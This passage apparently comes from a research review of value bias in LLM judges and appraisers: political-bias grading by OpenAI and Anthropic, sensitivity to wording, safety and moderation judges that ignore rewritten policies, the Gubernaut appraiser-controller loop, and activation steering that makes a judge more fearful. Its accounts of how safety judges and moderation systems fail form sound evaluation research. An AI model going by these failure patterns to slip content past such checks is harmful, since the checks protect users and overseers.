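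For the third check, the researchers replaced the countries' names with "Country X" and "Country Y" in a sample of the answers. The scores hardly moved, falling by only 0.20 points more for countries in conflict or tension than for fictional ones. But the score measures how unequal the treatment is, regardless of who benefits, and hiding the names had a larger effect on which side Claude judged to be favoured. Among the pairs in which Claude found that one side had the advantage, the share favouring Israel fell from 78% to 50%, the share favouring the United States from 79% to 54%, and the share favouring Ukraine only from 82% to 72%. In all, 11 of 24 countries moved towards balance. The judge may have had opinions about these countries, or it may have used relevant knowledge that the masking removed, and Abboud and colleagues say their design can't separate the two.

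Comparing two answers from the same model cancels a judge's bias only if the judge is equally biased towards both. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) explicitly make this assumption in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, which measures how far 13 models shift politically when users reveal who they are or what they think. Their three judges, each from a different model family, agreed closely on the models' initial political leanings (rank correlations of at least 0.91). They agreed less on the shifts when users revealed both identity and opinion (0.38 to 0.76). Differences are noisier than the scores behind them, but the judges would probably have agreed more if their biases had cancelled.

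### How OpenAI and Anthropic grade political bias

Both companies published political evaluations in late 2025 and used their own models as graders. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. The GPT-5 thinking model graded the answers of four OpenAI models for five kinds of bias, such as presenting a political opinion as the model's own. The two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors.

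The grader was one of those two GPT-5 models, and OpenAI reports no comparison with a second grader. The grader may have favored its own style, which could account for some of the improvement. OpenAI also found that strongly worded liberal questions drew more biased answers than strongly worded conservative ones. The difference could come from the answers or from the grader, and a grader from another model family would have helped to tell which. As in PoliticsBench, even the example answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity didn't score zero for bias, which OpenAI attributes to a strict rubric.

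Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares graders. The company gave six models 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives, such as requests for essays defending Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two replies in each pair were equally helpful. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Any bias the grader had towards Claude models was too small to put one of them first.

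On a subsample, the company repeated the grading with other models:

| Compared with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as grader | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict on even-handedness | 94% | 92% |
| Correlation of even-handedness scores | above 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Correlation of scores for including opposing views | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Correlation of refusal scores | 0.91 | 0.82 |

Much of the 92% agreement with GPT-5 could be due to chance, because most pairs were even-handed. If each grader accepted about 90% of the pairs, chance would produce 82% agreement, and 92% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.56. Anthropic notes that human graders in a similar evaluation agreed only 85% of the time. The models were more consistent than people, but this could be because they share a bias.

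The correlations were lower with GPT-5 than with the other Claude model on all three measures. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* traces the largest disagreement to Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted pairs in which one reply politely avoided the request or one side got a noticeably more persuasive essay. Claude rejected such pairs. Both graders had the same instructions, but Claude seems to have required equal substance, while GPT-5 sometimes accepted a neutral tone as even-handed. A model trained on GPT-5's verdicts might learn that it can be vague with one side.

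### Values or noise?

A verdict that a different wording can reverse may never have reflected a value. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make the best-known case for this view in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They asked five large models 180 opinion questions and changed only the order of the options, or whether the model answered with a number or in words. The answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries whose citizens had answered the same questions. Anyone who used one format to decide which country a model resembles could easily get a different result with another format.

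Earlier research had found that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues reproduced this finding when the model had to choose between two countries. When they added the option "no preference", GPT-4o chose it in every comparison among 11 countries, so its answers no longer ranked any country above another.

But many effects of wording have a consistent direction, unlike noise. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models political questions in two versions that differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The models' answers moved towards the side whose terms the question used. This reversed the model's position in 16.9% of pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones. The tendency isn't a fixed political value, since its direction depends on the question's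 wording. If an appraiser had the same tendency, its verdicts would shift towards the politics of whoever wrote the message.

Irrelevant context can also push verdicts in one direction. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, added short unrelated passages, some pleasant and some unpleasant, such as one about a foul smell. In the most extreme case, the unpleasant passages made Gemma 3 4B, a small model, 48 points more likely to call an everyday act wrong. Verdicts on long Reddit dilemmas also shifted, but the direction was not consistent across models. Short messages may therefore be more vulnerable to a consistent tilt than long ones, which is a concern because many appraisers read short messages.

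Some leanings hold up well when the wording changes. In PoliticsBench, no model's overall lean moved by more than 8.5 points on the 200-point scale as the scenarios unfolded, although paraphrasing made the scores for single traits less stable in the later stages. In Poli-Bias, the unequal treatment of countries in conflict was larger than the effect of rewording. When Abboud and colleagues gave the judge a different prompt that asked only which country came off better, it still named Ukraine over Russia and South Korea over North Korea, but its choice reversed for Israel and Palestine, China and Taiwan, and Saudi Arabia and Yemen. In the moral audits, verdicts that blamed the other person were fairly robust, but verdicts that blamed everyone or no one were not. Broad leanings thus seem more reliable than verdicts on close cases, which matter most when the judge has to apply a threshold or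 make a forced choice.

Khan and colleagues don't claim that such evaluations are fundamentally invalid, and their objection has less force against an audit of a particular judge than against a general claim about what a model values. A developer normally fixes the prompt, the scale and the permitted answers, so any bias this format produces affects every case the system handles, even if it would disappear in another format. If a system forced GPT-4o to choose between people from two countries, the model's unequal ranking would influence its choices. The ranking disappears when the model can answer "no preference", which is a good reason to offer that answer, provided the rest of the system can handle it sensibly.

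## Tests that give different judges the same written rules

Giving judges a written standard doesn't always prevent value bias. In Anthropic's test of political bias, for example, Claude and GPT-5 applied the same instructions differently. Researchers have tested whether a written standard is enough by checking whether different models apply the same rule in the same way, and whether their verdicts change when the rule changes.

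### Five judges and 56 rules

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) borrowed their approach from law, where courts must decide what vague statutes cover. They took 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023 and rephrased them as requirements, such as "Your response must demonstrate caution and conservative judgment." Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families judged whether real chatbot replies complied. For 20 of the rules, the models gave differing verdicts on more than half of the replies.

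The researchers measured disagreement with entropy. If a share p of the judges find that a reply complies, the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of the judges' verdicts on a reply is 0 when they are unanimous and 1 when they split evenly. With five judges, it can only be 0, 0.72 for a four-to-one split, or 0.97 for a three-to-two split. A rule's score is the average entropy over all replies.

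The judges disagreed most on the rule that requires a reply to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", along with fair treatment and protection against discrimination. They were split on 94% of replies, and the average entropy of 0.81 implies that they split three to two on just over half of the replies. Much of this disagreement may have little to do with equality, because most chatbot conversations don't touch on discrimination, and the rule leaves open whether a reply about a recipe complies if it never mentions the subject.

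He and colleagues also tested how each judge reads rules by default. They had it judge the same replies with no guidance, with an instruction to apply the rule's words literally (a narrow reading), and with an instruction to serve the rule's purpose (a broad reading). When the two readings led to opposite verdicts, the unguided verdict showed the judge's default. All five judges leaned towards broad readings on average, some more than others, but this varied by rule. Broad readings dominated for a rule about minimizing existential risks to humanity, while most judges read a rule against offending non-Western cultural traditions narrowly. A broad reading of a prohibition catches more replies, so a controller that enforces the prohibition would intervene more often with a judge that reads it broadly.

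Next, the researchers tried to reduce the disagreement. They gave all five judges the same instruction about how to interpret a rule, using 12 instructions adapted from legal practice. One, for example, was to treat any list in a rule as complete. They tested these on the five rules with the most disagreement:

| Rule (shortened) | Entropy without guidance | With the best instruction | With the worst instruction |
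|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Make few assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

The best instruction removed between a quarter and a third of the entropy, so most of the disagreement remained. No instruction was best for every rule. The instruction to treat lists as complete worked best for the rules on equality and human control but worst for the one on assumptions about the user. Instructions could also create disagreement. For the rule about humanity's benefit, all but one of them raised entropy on previously unanimous cases by more, on average, than they lowered it on disputed ones. Overall entropy still fell because few cases had been unanimous.

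### Separating interpretation from noise

He and colleagues ran each judge only once per case, so some of the splits could come from verdicts that were nearly random. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, included the comparison needed to check this. They studied a method in which a model writes principles that would explain which answers people preferred. Six models then applied the same 60 principles to pairs of answers, marking which answer each principle favoured or that it didn't apply.

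When two different models both considered a principle applicable, they agreed on the favoured answer 72.2% of the time. A single model that repeated the task agreed with itself 80.5% of the time, so much of the disagreement between models may come from inconsistency within each model.

The difference between these two figures has a precise meaning. Suppose that on a given pair, one model picks answer A with probability p and another with probability q. If their runs are independent, the two models disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two runs of the first model disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the second with probability 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of these last two from the first gives

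p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

The noise cancels, leaving only the difference between the models' tendencies. The average of (p − q)² is about 0.083. At one extreme, the models could always give opposite verdicts on 8.3% of pairs and have identical probabilities on the rest, so replacing the judge would reliably reverse a few verdicts. At the other extreme, their probabilities could differ by about 29 percentage points on every pair (the square root of 0.083 is about 0.29), so replacing the judge would shift the odds on every verdict.

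The estimate is rough, because the reported margins of error mean the excess disagreement could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 12 points, and the two comparisons don't cover exactly the same pairs. The excess also includes disagreement due to differences in ability. GPT-5.4 nano, the weakest model, agreed with each of the others only 65 to 67% of the time. GPT-4o agreed with DeepSeek v3.1 on 79.9% of cases, almost as often as the average model agreed with itself, but with the smaller GPT-4o mini on only 73.9%. Many of the principles were also about style, such as a preference for bullet points. The result is therefore good evidence that models interpret the same text differently, but weak evidence that their values cause the difference.

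Clearer wording did little to improve agreement. When Clifford and colleagues removed poor principles and rewrote others using cases where those principles had failed, agreement on the favoured answer rose only to 73.0%. Agreement on whether a principle applied fell from 82.8% to 80.9%.

A list of principles also leaves open how to weigh them against each other. The researchers compared the answers a model chose after reading the whole list with those chosen by a simple majority vote over the verdicts on each principle. The answers matched 73.4% of the time, and 78.4% with the improved principles. The model has to supply the missing weights itself, whereas a rubric can state them explicitly.

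### Changing the rule

Judges that ignored the rule but shared the same habits would also agree. Changing the rule while keeping the case the same is a better test of whether a judge follows the rule than measuring agreement between judges.

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) gave four small models the same written policies and had them judge whether an AI agent had acted safely. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed 32 to 71% of the verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe, as it should. The researchers also reworded the policy in ways that three annotators had certified as equivalent. This changed at most 9.1% of verdicts beyond the share that changed when they repeated the same prompt. Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy was the most disruptive edit for three of the four models.

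In Weng and colleagues' results, the smallest effect of a real change to the rules was more than three times the largest effect of a cosmetic one. This seems to contradict their conclusion that judges react to both kinds of change with "comparable strength". The much larger GPT-5.6 Sol showed no excess changes after rewording that kept the meaning the same. On this evidence, written rules strongly influence how strict a judge is.

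Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, reached a less favourable result with 13 judges, three of them built for safety. They varied the definition of unsafe content, for instance by declaring sexual content acceptable, but the judges mostly kept to the boundary they had learned in training. The judges responded more to new facts. Explaining recent slang in the prompt raised their average F1 by 0.06. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of relevant items found.) Most judges also followed an absurd definition under which ball sports are unsafe. Alloula and colleagues suggest that judges do not follow a definition when it conflicts with strong associations from safety training, and models are unlikely to have such associations with ball sports.

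The two studies are compatible because Weng and colleagues changed only how much risk the policy allowed, while Alloula and colleagues changed what counts as a risk. A written rule seems able to make a judge stricter or more lenient, but much less able to make it accept what it was trained to reject. This is a serious limitation for anyone trying to correct a value bias, because the new rule may contradict that bias directly.

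*LPG* (2026) varies this test by taking cases that violated a policy and deleting only the violated rule, so that nothing left in the policy prohibited the act. Qwen3-4B, when allowed to reason first, correctly switched to "safe" in 82% of cases, while DynaGuard-8B, a specialised guard model, did so in only 36%. The two models had performed about equally well with the full policy, so general accuracy doesn't explain the gap. With the whole policy deleted, however, both models called nearly everything safe, so DynaGuard wasn't simply enforcing its own values. It may have read the remaining rules broadly enough to cover the act.

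### Reclaimed slurs and content moderation

In content moderation, the controller removes a post or keeps it. Reclaimed slurs are a hard case because members of a group sometimes use a slur for their own group to show pride or affection. A policy can allow this use and still forbid the word as an attack.

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested whether definitions help models distinguish reclaimed uses of slurs from derogatory ones. They used 300 posts containing one of three slurs, directed at Black people, gay people or women. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post. The researchers tested four general-purpose models, four moderation systems and Perspective API, an older moderation service from Google. They then gave definitions of both uses to the systems that could accept them.

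The definitions raised F1 for four systems and lowered it for two. The other two moderation systems, LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard, couldn't be steered, and WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful. Agreement with the community's majority label was low, with kappas between −0.10 and 0.30, and was lowest for the slur against Black people.

Even the improvements are weaker than they look. Google's ShieldGemma gained the most overall, rising from 0.45 to 0.64 after the researchers added a statement that reclaimed language doesn't violate the policy. Its average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang attribute the gain to this general drop and found that the model was no better at separating the two uses. Raising the threshold for removal might have had much the same effect. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed, so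 a system that called every post reclaimed would have an F1 of 0.74 while letting through every derogatory post.

For the models that wrote out their verdicts, the prompt with definitions also included the assumption that the post's author belonged to the community. The annotators had made the same assumption when labelling the posts, but the basic prompt didn't mention it, so some of the improvement may come from this assumption rather than the definitions. On a real platform, the author's identity is often unknown, and rewording the rule can't provide that information.

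The definitions had a clearer effect on the models' explanations. Words such as "identity" and "camaraderie" became prominent, and "reclamatory", a word from the new prompt, became one of the most characteristic terms in explanations of derogatory verdicts. An explanation that repeats the rule is poor evidence that the judge applied it, though a moderator reading one could easily believe that the definition decided the case.

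Customers of many commercial services can't write the rule and can only choose a threshold for the provider's score. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to services from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. All five missed hate speech that used coded language, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. They also flagged too many reclaimed slurs and replies that argued against hate. No single threshold can correct both errors, as with any bias that depends on content.

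Hartmann and colleagues found that the services often relied on words for groups, such as "black", to predict hate. This is probably a shortcut learned from training data rather than a considered view about whose speech to protect. It still places a greater burden on people who use those words to describe themselves.

### Narrower rules, examples and human decisions

Judges apply written rules most consistently when the rules prohibit something specific. In a test by He and colleagues, one judge, Qwen2.5 32B, applied each rule under all 12 interpretive instructions. Disagreement across the readings, measured as entropy, never exceeded 0.05 for rules against threats, insults and specific medical advice, but it reached 0.54 for the rule about minimizing existential risks.

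They then had a smaller model rewrite five rules to reduce this disagreement. One rule required replies to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The revised version said that replies must not "promote or condone" them, and its entropy fell from 0.27 to 0.03, probably because the new wording makes clear that a reply that never mentions torture complies. The best revisions brought the entropy of all five rules below 0.10.

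One of the two problems with these revisions is that all 12 readings came from the same model, so the low entropy doesn't show that different models would agree. For example, Qwen2.5 32B applied the equality rule almost identically under every instruction, yet the five judges disagreed more on that rule than on any other.

Rewriting a rule can also change what it requires. A reply that fails to object to torture when it should would break the original rule but not the revised one. Some changes were much worse, such as when one rewriting method turned a rule about long-term risks to humanity into a demand for an original "song or rhyme" that promotes good behaviour. Judges could easily agree when applying that rule, since almost every reply breaks it. He et al. had seven people check whether the rewrites kept the original meaning, and a developer would need to do the same.

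Examples can clarify a rule that is hard to make more specific. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares models with courts, where earlier decisions show how a general rule applies to particular facts. A moderation policy could include posts that people have already judged, some allowed and some not. But when several readings fit the precedents equally well, human judges fall back on principles and values, and a model given a few examples will probably do something similar.

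Examples can also be used to train a judge. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) built a set of 10,939 training examples that includes pairs in which changing the policy or the agent's behaviour reverses the correct verdict. A judge can't get these pairs right by remembering which acts are usually bad. But the training has to cover varied policies. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), an image classifier trained only on the most permissive policy called every image safe under stricter ones.

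Before relying on a written rule, a developer can have people decide a set of test cases and then run the judge on them with the rule intact, reworded, loosened and deleted. The human decisions are essential because the judge's verdicts can be consistent and still wrong. The most informative cases are those near the rule's boundary and those where the rule contradicts what models usually learn about safety. If the right verdict depends on something the judge isn't given, such as who wrote a post, better wording won't help. Chance and Chang recommend sending those cases to human reviewers.

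## Running systems in which one model appraises and a controller acts

Tests of written rules end with a verdict, but in a running system a controller acts on the verdict, the conversation continues, and the controller combines the next verdict with whatever it has stored from earlier ones. Few published systems of this kind are described in enough detail to trace how an appraiser's bias would move through them. Gubernaut, the layer Sharma built to keep chatbots calm, is one of the few, but its evaluation never varied the appraiser.

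### From a message to an instruction

Gubernaut handles each message in four steps.

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rates the message's intensity I from 0 to 1 and its valence v from −1 (hostile) to +1 (friendly).
2. Fixed code computes the provocation, P = I × max(0, −v). A friendly message has a provocation of zero, however intense it is.
3. The code updates a running number called arousal. It adds a constant gain g times P, subtracts a constant decay d, and keeps the result within fixed limits:

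   new arousal = old arousal + g × P − d

4. Depending on arousal, the code picks an instruction for the host model (the one that writes the reply) and limits how random its choice of words can be.

When arousal is high, Gubernaut enters a guarded mode and instructs the host model to respond to the evidence and ignore the hostility. If the user keeps repeating the same point, Gubernaut instructs the model to try a new angle. For a few turns after a hostile episode, it instructs the model to treat the tension as over and engage afresh.

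The first version of the formula added up intensity alone. Sincere apologies are often intense, so arousal rose while the user was apologising. Sharma fixed this by including valence, but the same fault would return with an appraiser that couldn't tell remorse from anger.

Two other parts of the program depend on the sign of the valence. A single very intense message switches on the guarded mode if its valence is negative, and the instruction to engage afresh appears only if the valence is zero or above. The difference between −0.05 and +0.05 can therefore determine how the system responds to an intense, sarcastic remark. Sharma also acknowledges that valence measures tone, not intent, so an attack in a warm tone can pass as friendly.

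### Small differences add up

The real values of g and d are unpublished, so suppose that the gain is 0.5 and the decay 0.1. A user sends a series of blunt messages, and two appraisers both rate their intensity at 0.6. They differ slightly on how hostile the messages are:

| | Valence −0.3 | Valence −0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Provocation | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Amount added to arousal | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Change per turn after decay | −0.01 | +0.02 |
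| Arousal after ten turns, starting from 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

If the guarded mode begins at 0.4, the second appraiser's system enters it on the fifth turn, while the first appraiser's system never does. Yet the two ratings are only a twentieth of the valence scale apart. (Gubernaut also rescales arousal against two other quantities, which this example leaves out.)

Arousal rises whenever I × (−v) is greater than d/g, which is 0.2 here. At an intensity of 0.6, this happens when valence is below −0.33, and the two appraisers' scores fall on either side of that value. The gap between the two systems' arousal grows by 0.03 every turn until arousal reaches one of its limits, whereas with a simple threshold on each message, an offset would shift every score by the same amount without accumulating.

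The decay also gives some protection against small errors. An appraiser that rates neutral messages of the same intensity at −0.1 instead of 0 adds only 0.03 per turn, which is less than the decay removes, so the error doesn't build up. The average error over ordinary traffic is therefore a poor guide to the damage. An appraiser could be slightly too harsh on thousands of polite messages without consequence and still do real harm in a few long, tense conversations.

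Random errors in the ratings don't cancel completely either, because max(0, −v) discards errors towards friendliness and keeps errors towards hostility. If the ratings of a neutral message vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of max(0, −v) is about 0.08, as though the message were mildly hostile. With the constants above, the decay would offset this too.

Some designs have no such fixed decay. *PsychoAgent* (Amanlou, Abed Azad and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose emotional state is a set of numbers from 0 to 10. After each step, a language model proposes a change to the state, and code adds a tenth of that change. If the proposals for one of these numbers were always 0.5 too high, that number would drift from the middle of the scale to the top in 100 steps, unless the model corrected for the drift. Amanlou and colleagues tested how the agent retrieves memories,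 but not what happens when a different model proposes the changes.

### What the evaluation tested

Sharma ran Gubernaut with four host models, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and compared each with the same model without Gubernaut. All four models then judged all the replies on a scale from 1 (calm) to 5 (highly reactive), which gives 16 combinations of host and judge. The replies with Gubernaut were rated calmer in 15 of them, and the difference was statistically significant in 13.

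The three combinations without a significant difference all had GPT-5.5 as the host. Its replies were already calm without the layer, so there was little to improve, and its interface doesn't accept the limit on randomness. Its largest gain was 0.18 points, compared with 1.12 to 1.80 for Gemini. The regulated replies scored worse in only one combination, GPT-5.5 judged by Gemini, and that difference of 0.04 points is effectively zero.

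The 16 combinations vary only the model that writes the replies and the model that judges them. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the appraising in all of them, so they don't test the appraiser. Keeping the appraiser fixed was sensible for testing the controller, because differences between hosts then couldn't come from different appraisers.

The test messages were also poorly suited to revealing an appraiser's bias. The counts of 15 and 13 come from 17 single messages, so arousal had no time to build up. Most were provocations, and seem to have been obvious ones. In a practice run with earlier models, the guarded mode switched on all 42 times it should have and stayed off all nine times the message was neutral. Any competent appraiser would probably have sorted these messages the same way. Appraisers with different values are more likely to disagree about bluntness, sarcasm or swearing between friends.

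Another flaw in the scoring is that it rewards calm replies whether or not the message called for a guarded one. An appraiser that classified ordinary bluntness as hostility would switch on the guarded mode too often, and the replies might score even better. Only the three neutral messages could have revealed this error.

An earlier practice run suggests that much of the calm may not depend on the appraiser. A bug in the test software dropped the valence, so provocation was always zero and the guarded mode never switched on, but the results still passed. Sharma attributes this to the rest of the setup, which includes a calm default instruction, a lower randomness setting and a description of the system's identity written to discourage flattery. Sharma's next priority is a comparison with a plain, fixed instruction to stay calm, which would show how much the controller adds.

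The longer conversations reveal more about the control loop. Sharma wrote five ten-turn scripts, two of which end with the user apologising after an attack. Arousal rose during the attack and fell by 0.065 to 0.080 per turn during the apologies in the three models with published figures. Since the code is deterministic, the appraiser must have rated the apologies as low in provocation.

Judging by the same figures, the appraiser's ratings may depend on more than the user's words. On the first apologetic turn, arousal was 0.293 with GPT-5.5 as host and 0.345 with Gemini, although the user's lines were identical. Sharma attributes the difference to the conversation so far, which the appraiser also takes in. Some of it could be chance, because the appraiser's ratings vary between runs.

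### The worldview objection

Sharma raises the main objection to the design. If Claude's idea of intensity and valence differs from other models' or people's, the controller's constants are tuned to Claude's idea, and the system may be less independent of any one developer than it looks. The reply is that the appraiser sends only numbers, though Sharma adds that "bounding is not refuting". Sending only numbers does not protect against a biased appraiser, because the numbers would contain the bias.

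One result might reflect such an effect, but it appeared in only one of four hosts, which is too little evidence for a conclusion. Sharma measured how much self-reference in the replies increased by the end of a script that begins with flattery and turns to contempt. Regulation reduced this increase in GPT-5.5, Gemini and Grok but enlarged it in Claude Opus 4.8, from 0.75 to 1.17 points. Sharma suspects a trait of the Claude family but notes that the design can't isolate it, because Claude models also serve as the appraiser and as one of the judges.

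Swapping the appraiser would test this directly, and Sharma has planned two swaps, one with a model from another family and one with an open-weight model. The design would pass if all four hosts still calmed down after the apologies and the pattern of positive and negative differences across the 16 combinations stayed the same. In August 2026, the project page of Gubernaut Research, the organisation behind the system, listed no results from a swap, and none appear to have been published since. The page now promotes a tool that stops AI agents stuck in a loop, and the tests it reports measure how much money the tool saves, not whether the appraiser reads hostility fairly.

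The planned criteria also seem too easy to meet. If the system passed its practice run without any valence data, it could probably keep its 15 positive results even with quite a bad appraiser. A more sensitive test would send the same messages to both appraisers, run both sets of ratings through the same code, and count the turns on which the host would get different instructions. This count requires no new replies or judges. People could then review only those turns to decide which instruction was warranted.

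Outsiders can't easily run this test because Sharma, the paper's only author, withheld the constants, the appraiser's prompt, the judges' scoring guide and the test messages. Keeping the messages secret prevents developers from training on them, and anyone can judge the replies again using the published transcripts. But nobody else can give the original messages to a second appraiser. No people have rated the replies yet, although a small human panel is planned.

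### A crowd that panics with one model and not with another

The closest thing to an appraiser swap in a running system comes from a crowd simulation. In *How Affect Propagates Among LLM Agents* (Durupinar, 2026), each simulated person has a personality and a mood, measured as valence and arousal from −1 to +1. Arousal here means a person's level of activation, not Gubernaut's running total. About every three seconds, a language model receives a description of what the person sees and hears, and returns a new target mood along with a facial expression, a gesture, a sound and a way of moving. Code then moves the mood halfway to the target. People nearby perceive the outward behaviour, and this feeds into their own appraisals. No rule makes emotions spread, so any contagion has to come from the appraisals.

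In one scenario, 26 people stand in a long, narrow lane, and four at one end start out panicked. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the panic travelled down the lane at about a metre per second. Durupinar then replaced Gemini with GPT-4o mini and kept the scene and the starting moods the same. Nobody else panicked in any of the 20 runs, whereas every matching run with Gemini produced a wave of panic.

A separate test helps explain the difference. Each model appraised four scenes (calm, alarming, joyful and angry) 40 times for an emotionally stable person and 40 times for an anxious one.

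| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap in valence between the two people | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Average gap in arousal between the two people | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Variation in valence between repeats (standard deviation) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

All three models put the scenes in a sensible order, with joy more pleasant than calm and alarm less pleasant. They differed in how much a person's character affected their readings, and it had little effect on GPT-4o mini's. A developer who checked only the order would have considered the models interchangeable.

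Only the model changed, so it must have caused the panic to disappear. It is less clear that its appraisals did, because the same model also chooses how people behave. With Gemini, the four panicked people showed outward alarm in 98% of their appraisals. With GPT-4o mini they did so in 3%, so the others had almost nothing to react to. If the four had screamed, GPT-4o mini might well have spread the panic, because in the separate test it gave the alarming scene a valence of −0.49 and an arousal of 0.56, within the range that Durupinar counts as panic. Using Gemini for the four and GPT-4o mini for everyone else would settle whether it spreads panic.

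The simulation also shows how strongly a system can react when appraisals reinforce one another. In a building evacuation where the alarm was ambiguous and nobody started out panicked, Durupinar raised the crowd's average neuroticism from 0.3 to 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The share of appraisals with visible signs of alarm rose from 4% to 70%. Durupinar changed the personalities in the prompts, not the model, but a model that tended to read ambiguous events as threats could plausibly alarm a crowd in the same way.

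How strongly an anxious person should react is hardly a question of values, and Durupinar didn't compare the simulation with real crowds, so there is no standard for calling either model biased. But the swap does show that two models that rank situations alike can make the same system behave very differently.

### Making a model more fearful

Replacing one model with another changes abilities, style and values all at once. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) instead changed a single internal feature of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes in both images and text. The model's task was to describe the damage in photographs of buildings after an earthquake, then use similar past cases and official inspection rules to classify each building as safe, restricted or unsafe.

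As a model processes an input, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Zhou showed the model photographs of frightening and neutral scenes, after removing any that showed disasters or damaged buildings. Zhou took the difference between the two sets of activations as a "fear" direction and added it to the model's activations while the model assessed the buildings.

| | Normal model | With fear added |
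|---|---|---|
| Unsafe buildings classified as unsafe, out of 37 | 10 | 28 |
| Other buildings classified as unsafe, out of 28 | 0 | about 10 |

The model caught 75.7% of unsafe buildings, up from 27.0%. The figure of about ten false alarms follows from the statistics below. When Zhou subtracted the direction instead, the model classified no buildings as unsafe. Adding a random direction of the same size, or one for happiness, had no significant effect.

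To find out whether the model had become better at its task or just quicker to raise the alarm, Zhou used signal detection theory. Let H be the share of unsafe buildings that the model catches, F the share of other buildings that it wrongly flags, and z the function that converts a share into a position on a bell curve. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

d′ measures how well the model tells unsafe buildings from the rest, and c measures how much evidence it requires before calling one unsafe. With fear added, c fell from 1.35 to −0.16, so the model required far less evidence. d′ fell from 1.52 to 1.03, so the model didn't become any better at telling the buildings apart. The size of the drop in d′ is uncertain because the normal model raised no false alarms, and the formula needs a correction when the false-alarm rate is zero.

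Most would say it is worth sending people away from ten usable buildings to keep them out of 18 more dangerous ones, but that depends on how one weighs the two mistakes. The added direction changed the balance between those mistakes, as a value bias could, while the photographs, instructions and rules stayed the same. The study is therefore good evidence that a model's internal state can change how cautious its verdicts are.

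When Zhou added fear only while the model was describing the damage, and not during the final classification, 94% of the effect remained. The descriptions had changed, and the classifications followed from them. The criterion c describes the whole process, so a change in c doesn't mean that the last step became stricter. An inspector who checked whether each classification matched its description might have found nothing wrong. A controller such as Gubernaut's is in a similar position because it receives only the appraiser's report.

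The experiment covers one model and 65 buildings, and the effect could come from negative emotion in general rather than fear in particular. Zhou had hoped to use sadness as a comparison but found no strength at which the sadness direction worked. The experiment also doesn't show that ordinary models differ in this way, since Qwen might be less cautious than another model for reasons unrelated to the fear direction.

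### Where a judge's bias sits

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to biases that judges already had. They gave judges the same answer with and without an irrelevant cue, such as a label crediting it to GPT-4 or GPT-2, or a note that 92% of reviewers had found it helpful. In three open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, they measured how the activations shifted when the cue clearly changed the score.

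Adding that movement to the activations for an answer without the cue reproduced the biased score. Subtracting it when the cue was present brought the score back to normal. Random changes of the same size had about a tenth of the effect. Each type of cue had its own direction, which became more distinct in the model's later layers.

Xu and colleagues claim only that a change in activations can produce a bias, which doesn't prove that the bias normally arises that way. In Zhou's results, for example, the individual neurons that Qwen needed to recognise fear in photographs contributed nothing to the effect on buildings, even though the broader fear direction had a large effect.

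Most of the cues that Xu and colleagues used produce formal biases. The bias closest to a value bias comes from a note about the author's social group, for example that an extremist wrote the answer. Extending the method to values would be harder, because someone would have to decide how hostile blunt messages really are before they could find a direction for "reads bluntness as hostility".

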